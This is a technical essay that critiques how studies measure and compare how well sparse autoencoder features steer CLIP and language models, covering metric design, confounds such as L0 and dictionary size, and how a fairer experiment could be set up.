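A researcher with several SAEs can average the steering scores of each one's features and keep the SAE with the highest average. This average can hide large differences. Suppose dictionaries A and B each have 1,000 features. In A, 100 features score 1 and the rest 0, while every feature in B scores 0.1. Both average 0.1, although B has no feature that steers well. Dictionary C has 10,000 features, of which 500 score 1 and the rest 0. It averages only 0.05, but it has five times as many good features as A.

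### A steerability metric for CLIP

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors (embeddings) in the same space, and an image's embedding points in a similar direction to that of a fitting description. Words can therefore serve as a readout for steering an image model. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, score a feature as follows:

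1. Encode a vocabulary of 5,000 words with the text encoder.
2. Encode an image, take the dot product of its embedding with each word's embedding, and apply a softmax, which turns the dot products into probabilities that sum to 1.
3. Set the feature's activation to a chosen strength at every patch of the image, and compute the probabilities again.
4. Square the change in each word's probability, add up the squares, and average over images.

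With $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde P_i(v)$ for the probability of word $v$ before and after steering on image $i$, the steerability of feature $f$ is

$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2.$$

Squaring the gains gives a higher score to features that concentrate the added probability on fewer words. If steering adds a total probability of 1, spread evenly over $n$ words, each word gains $1/n$ and contributes $1/n^2$, so the score is $n\cdot 1/n^2=1/n$. A feature that promotes one word scores 1, and a feature that promotes ten words equally scores 0.1.

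But the score also depends on how much probability moves. A total gain of $T$ spread evenly over $n$ words scores $T^2/n$, so a weak, focused effect can score the same as a strong, diffuse one:

| What steering does | Score | Total gain $T$ | Number of words, $T^2/S_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to "dragon" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adds 0.25 to each of four words | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Reporting the last two columns instead of the score would separate strength from focus. For example, the paper's "tree" and "apache" features have similar scores, but steering the first promotes tree concepts precisely, while steering the second spreads probability over "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other words related to helicopters.

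The $1/n$ rule also leaves out the words that lose probability. This makes little difference if the loss is spread over thousands of words. But if CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 before steering, losing that probability adds 0.81 to the score. A feature that merely spreads it over the whole vocabulary would score about 0.81 without promoting any concept. Counting only gains in probability would fix this.

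### What the vocabulary and the softmax contribute

A feature can't score well if the vocabulary lacks a word for its concept. When Joseph and colleagues steered one feature, the ten words it promoted most included "sand", "desert" and "beach", but no single word dominated. They suspect that the right word was missing and suggest a larger vocabulary. Adding words could raise that feature's score but lower the scores of others. For example, if a "dragon" feature scores 1 and the researcher adds "wyvern" to the vocabulary, the two words might split the probability equally, which would lower the score to 0.5 even though the steered embedding is the same.

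The softmax output depends on the scale of the dot products. Suppose two words have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with an image. Multiplying the similarities by 100 before the softmax makes the first word 148 times as probable as the second, while multiplying by 10 makes it only 1.6 times as probable. With embeddings of length 1 and no multiplier, no word in a 5,000-word vocabulary could get a probability above about 0.15%, so every feature would score close to zero. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same vocabulary and scale.

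Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the metric ignores meaning, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as well as one that promotes two synonyms. They propose a supplementary measure, the average distance of the promoted words' embeddings from the mean embedding $\mu$ of the vocabulary, weighted by probability:

$$D_f=\sum_v P(v\mid f)\,\|v-\mu\|.$$

They justify it for a vocabulary spread uniformly over the unit sphere, where $\mu$ is close to zero. But then every word is about 1 away from $\mu$, so $D_f$ is about 1 for every feature. A better choice would be the length of the average promoted embedding, $\|\sum_v P(v\mid f)\,v\|$. For two equally promoted words, this length is 0.97 if their embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, and 0.71 if they are orthogonal.

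### How many CLIP features are steerable?

The main results use a steering strength of 150, because higher values produced no further change. At this strength, the metric therefore doesn't show how much steering a feature needs, and neither does the output score. Joseph and colleagues note that such strong steering may push activations outside their normal range, and that the right strength may differ for other SAEs and models.

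In a sample of 12,000 of the 49,152 features in an SAE for layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.10, the threshold for calling a feature steerable. A feature can pass by spreading all the probability evenly over fewer than ten words, or by raising a single word's probability by 0.32. About 100 features moved nearly all the probability to one concept.

To compare the SAE with the model's own neurons (here, the 768 coordinates of the residual stream), they steered a quarter of each. The features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons reached about 50. This is an advantage for someone who wants to control many concepts. But a quarter of the neurons is only 192, so they reached one word for every four neurons tested, compared with one for every 22 features. Some of this difference is expected, because the more features one tests, the more often they repeat a word already reached. Testing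 192 random features would show whether a typical feature is better than a typical neuron. The paper reports that similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable and attributes the SAE's advantage to its size.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang and colleagues trained their 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. All had about 16,000 features. From each SAE they took 100 random features and calculated two averages.

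To compute the interpretability score, a language model writes a label for a feature from passages that activate it, then uses that label to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. The steering score is AxBench's combined rating of the steered text, at whichever of six strengths scored best for that feature on separate prompts.

To measure whether the two scores rank the SAEs alike, they used Kendall's coefficient, which compares SAEs in pairs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Take four invented SAEs:

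| SAE | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Of the six pairs, A–B and C–D disagree and the other four agree. The coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, so it is $(4-2)/6=0.33$. Wang and colleagues used a version, $\tau_b$, that also adjusts the denominator for ties.

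Across the 4,005 pairs formed by the 90 SAEs, $\tau_b$ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are few ties, about 65% of the pairs have the same order on interpretability and steering, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The more interpretable of two SAEs is therefore more likely to be the better one for steering, but it is the worse one in about a third of pairs.

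Wang and colleagues then grouped the SAEs by one property at a time and averaged the coefficients within groups:

| SAEs in each group share | SAEs per group | $\tau_b$, all sampled features | $\tau_b$, features selected for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one group) | 90 | 0.298 | 0.082 |
| Design | 18 | 0.258 | 0.062 |
| L0 | 15 | 0.165 | 0.100 |
| Model | 30 | 0.327 | 0.054 |

The association before selection is weakest among SAEs with the same L0, where the 95% interval includes zero. It varies with L0, from 0.54 at the lowest level to −0.22 at the second highest. Part of the overall association may therefore come from L0.

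L0 affects the interpretability score directly, because it changes the prediction task. Ten of the 14 test passages are random, and each is 21 tokens long. With 16,384 features and an L0 of 50, the average feature fires on 0.3% of tokens, so it would fire in about 6% of random passages if its activations were independent. With an L0 of 820, that figure is 66%. A judge who always predicted that random passages don't activate the feature would nearly always be right about them at low L0, however poor the label, but usually wrong at high L0.

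None of these groupings isolates a single cause. For example, SAEs that share an L0 still differ in both model and design. Comparing the five SAEs that share both a model and an L0 would isolate the effect of design. There are 18 such groups, each with ten pairs to compare.

Both scores also depend on the labels, because each SAE has to steer towards its own features' labels. A wrong label can therefore lower both its interpretability and its steering score. Some labels are also easier to match than others. One feature's label refers to gravitational lensing, while another's refers to technical or numerical concepts in various contexts, which many answers would match without any steering.

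Noise, by contrast, makes the association look weaker than it is. If the steering scores of individual features have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 features has a standard error of 0.03. In Gemma 2 2B, the average scores of the five designs differed by only 0.025 before selection, so many pairs of SAEs may be too close to rank reliably.

### After selecting features for steering

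Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison after using Δ Token Confidence to select features that strongly change the model's next-token confidence. The association fell to 0.082, a value that could be due to chance. They conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the features that steer best.

The comparison doesn't quite test that claim, because the steering score now comes from a few selected features while the interpretability score is still the average over the SAE's whole sample. The result shows that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor predictor of how well its best features steer. With fewer features, the steering score is also noisier, which would weaken any association.

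Wang and colleagues also steered with only the most interpretable tenth of each SAE's features. Compared with using all the features, steering scores were about 35% lower in Gemma 2 2B and 19% lower in Gemma 2 9B, but 10% higher in Qwen 2.5 3B. Because this experiment tests individual features more directly, it is better evidence that a clear label is a poor reason to choose a feature for steering.

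In an earlier preprint, Wang and colleagues correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection and found a coefficient of −0.069. The same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting score, and more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, so this measure was biased against them. The published version avoids the problem by using the steering score after selection.

### Steering success with weight regularisation

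A change in training can also change which features an SAE has, and therefore which ones are averaged. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of an SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with decoder vectors fixed at length 1, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. Their steering test compared an SAE trained with the penalty to one trained without it, both with 40 active features per token.

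They added each feature's decoder direction at a strength of 5 while the model wrote. GPT-5.1 then compared the steered and unsteered texts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant both texts were equally related to the feature's label. A score of 4 or more counted as a success.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Features sampled | 300 | 300 |
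| Features with a valid explanation | 300 | 185 |
| Steered texts (three per feature) | 900 | 555 |
| Successes | 57 (6.3%) | 72 (13.0%) |

The success rate roughly doubled, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's test treats the three texts for each feature as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. But even if all three always had the same outcome, so that only the number of features counted, the p-value would be about 0.01.

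The larger problem is the 115 features without a valid explanation. Jedryszek and Crook leave them out and say that their result applies only to explained features. A researcher who picked a surviving feature at random would often get an unexplained one and couldn't steer towards its concept. If we count these features as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 72 out of 900, or 8.0%. The advantage over 6.3% is then small enough to be due to chance.

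The ranking reverses when the dictionaries are compared by their number of successful features. On a typical prompt, the larger dictionary has about 1,040 successes (6.3% of 16,384 features), while the penalised SAE has about 136 (8.0% of its 1,699 surviving features). Even at a 13% success rate, the penalised SAE would have only about 220. Many features in the larger dictionary may duplicate one another, so the difference in distinct concepts could be smaller.

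With success rates this low, the judge should also compare pairs of unsteered texts, which can differ by chance in how closely they relate to a label. If 4% of those pairs scored 4 or more, steering would account for only 2.3 percentage points of the success rate without the penalty and 9 with it.

Jedryszek and Crook suggest that the penalty helps by removing redundant features that interfere with steering. As with crowded features, this explanation fails for additive steering, because the edit doesn't use the rest of the dictionary. The penalty must help by changing which directions survive, or the directions themselves. They also suspect much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, and propose testing an SAE trained without the penalty but with about as many surviving features. This is the most useful next experiment, because it would separate the effect of the penalty from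 the effect of dictionary size.

### Is an equal strength an equal push?

The three studies chose steering strengths in different ways, so their averages measure different things.

| Study | Strength | What the average mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Activation set to 150 | The effect of very strong steering |
| Wang and colleagues | Best of six multiples of the feature's maximum activation | How useful each feature is after tuning |
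| Jedryszek and Crook | Decoder direction times 5 | Success at one fixed length |

In the regularisation study, a strength of 5 adds a vector of length 5 in both SAEs, because every decoder vector has length 1. Both SAEs use the same layer of the same model, so the added vector is also the same fraction of a given residual vector's norm. But it may differ relative to the features' natural activations. If a typical feature reaches a maximum of 20 in one SAE and 5 in the other, a strength of 5 is a quarter of the maximum in the first and the full maximum in the second.

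Vectors of equal length can also have unequal effects on the output. In GPT-2, features from SAEs with a lower L0 had stronger effects at the same length. A researcher who wants to know which SAE has the more sensitive directions should keep the lengths equal and treat this difference as a result, not an unfair advantage. One who wants the most control for a given amount of disruption should compare the SAEs at equal KL divergence or equal damage to the text.

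The ranking of the two SAEs may also change with steering strength, as the ranking of two features can. Jedryszek and Crook tried several ways of setting the strength and found that scaling it to the residual stream gave the best average judge score, while a fixed strength often gave more scores of 4 or above. The setting that looks best can therefore depend on the summary statistic, even when the features are the same.

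### Which features belong in the average?

Dead features lower an average over the whole dictionary. In the penalised SAE, steering succeeds for 8.0% of the surviving features, but for only 0.8% of the 16,384 original features. Leaving out dead features is reasonable when measuring how well a usable feature steers, but both SAEs need the same test for deadness.

Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. In an SAE without the penalty, this test can count dead features as alive. Each feature starts with matching encoder and decoder directions, so one that never fires may keep a cosine near 1. With the penalty, its weights shrink to zero and the test excludes it. The effect was probably small here, because all 300 features sampled from the unpenalised SAE received valid explanations. If 1% of its features had been impossible to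 explain, a sample of 300 would have missed them all only about 5% of the time. Counting how often each feature fires on the same held-out text would be a safer test.

Comparing only features that appear in both dictionaries would avoid differences in what the features represent. Jedryszek and Crook paired features across SAEs trained with different random seeds. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with cosine similarities above 0.7. Fewer than 2% of features were shared across three seeds without the penalty, compared with about 35% of the surviving features with it. A comparison limited to shared features would therefore leave out almost all of an ordinary SAE, even when the other SAE was a copy trained on the same data with a different seed.

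Their matching also ignores the sign of the cosine. This may be acceptable for measuring reproducibility, but opposite decoder directions steer in opposite ways, so a steering comparison should require a positive cosine. A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose match because, by the gradient formula, the effects of a small edit along two such directions can differ by up to 0.77 times the length of the gradient.

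L0 and width also change what a feature represents. A wide SAE may have separate features for tennis, football and chess where a narrow one has a single feature for games. The narrow SAE then has the advantage if the judge scores text on whether it is about games, and the wide one does if the judge scores it on chess. If each SAE is steered towards its own labels, the two are scored on different concepts.

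### A fairer comparison

For a researcher who wants to control a model, the best test starts with a list of concepts that comes from neither SAE, such as tags written by people. For each concept, the researcher uses one set of texts to choose a feature from each SAE, then steers that feature on another set. Each SAE should have the same number of candidate features per concept. If an SAE has no suitable feature for a concept, that counts as a failure. Both SAEs are then tested on the same task, and a larger dictionary gets credit for covering more concepts but not for having more duplicates.

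To measure how well a typical feature steers, a researcher should sample at random from the features that fire on a shared set of texts. Features without a usable label should stay in the sample. They can still be scored without one, for example by the change in KL divergence compared with random directions of the same length.

A test of a training method should compare SAEs from the same model and layer, with similar L0 and numbers of live features. Where these can't match exactly, researchers can train SAEs with each method at several sizes and L0 values and compare the resulting curves. Steering at several vector lengths would show whether one SAE is better at all the strengths tested or only at some. Plotting the distribution of scores and reporting how many features score above a useful level would show whether the average depends on a few features.

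Such a study needs more features than most researchers have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 6% and 8%, it needs about 2,500 features from each SAE, with one text per feature. A large sample from one SAE of each kind gives a precise comparison of those two SAEs, but the difference could still come from their random seeds. To draw a conclusion about the training method, researchers have to train several SAEs with each method and check that the difference between methods is larger than the differences between seeds.
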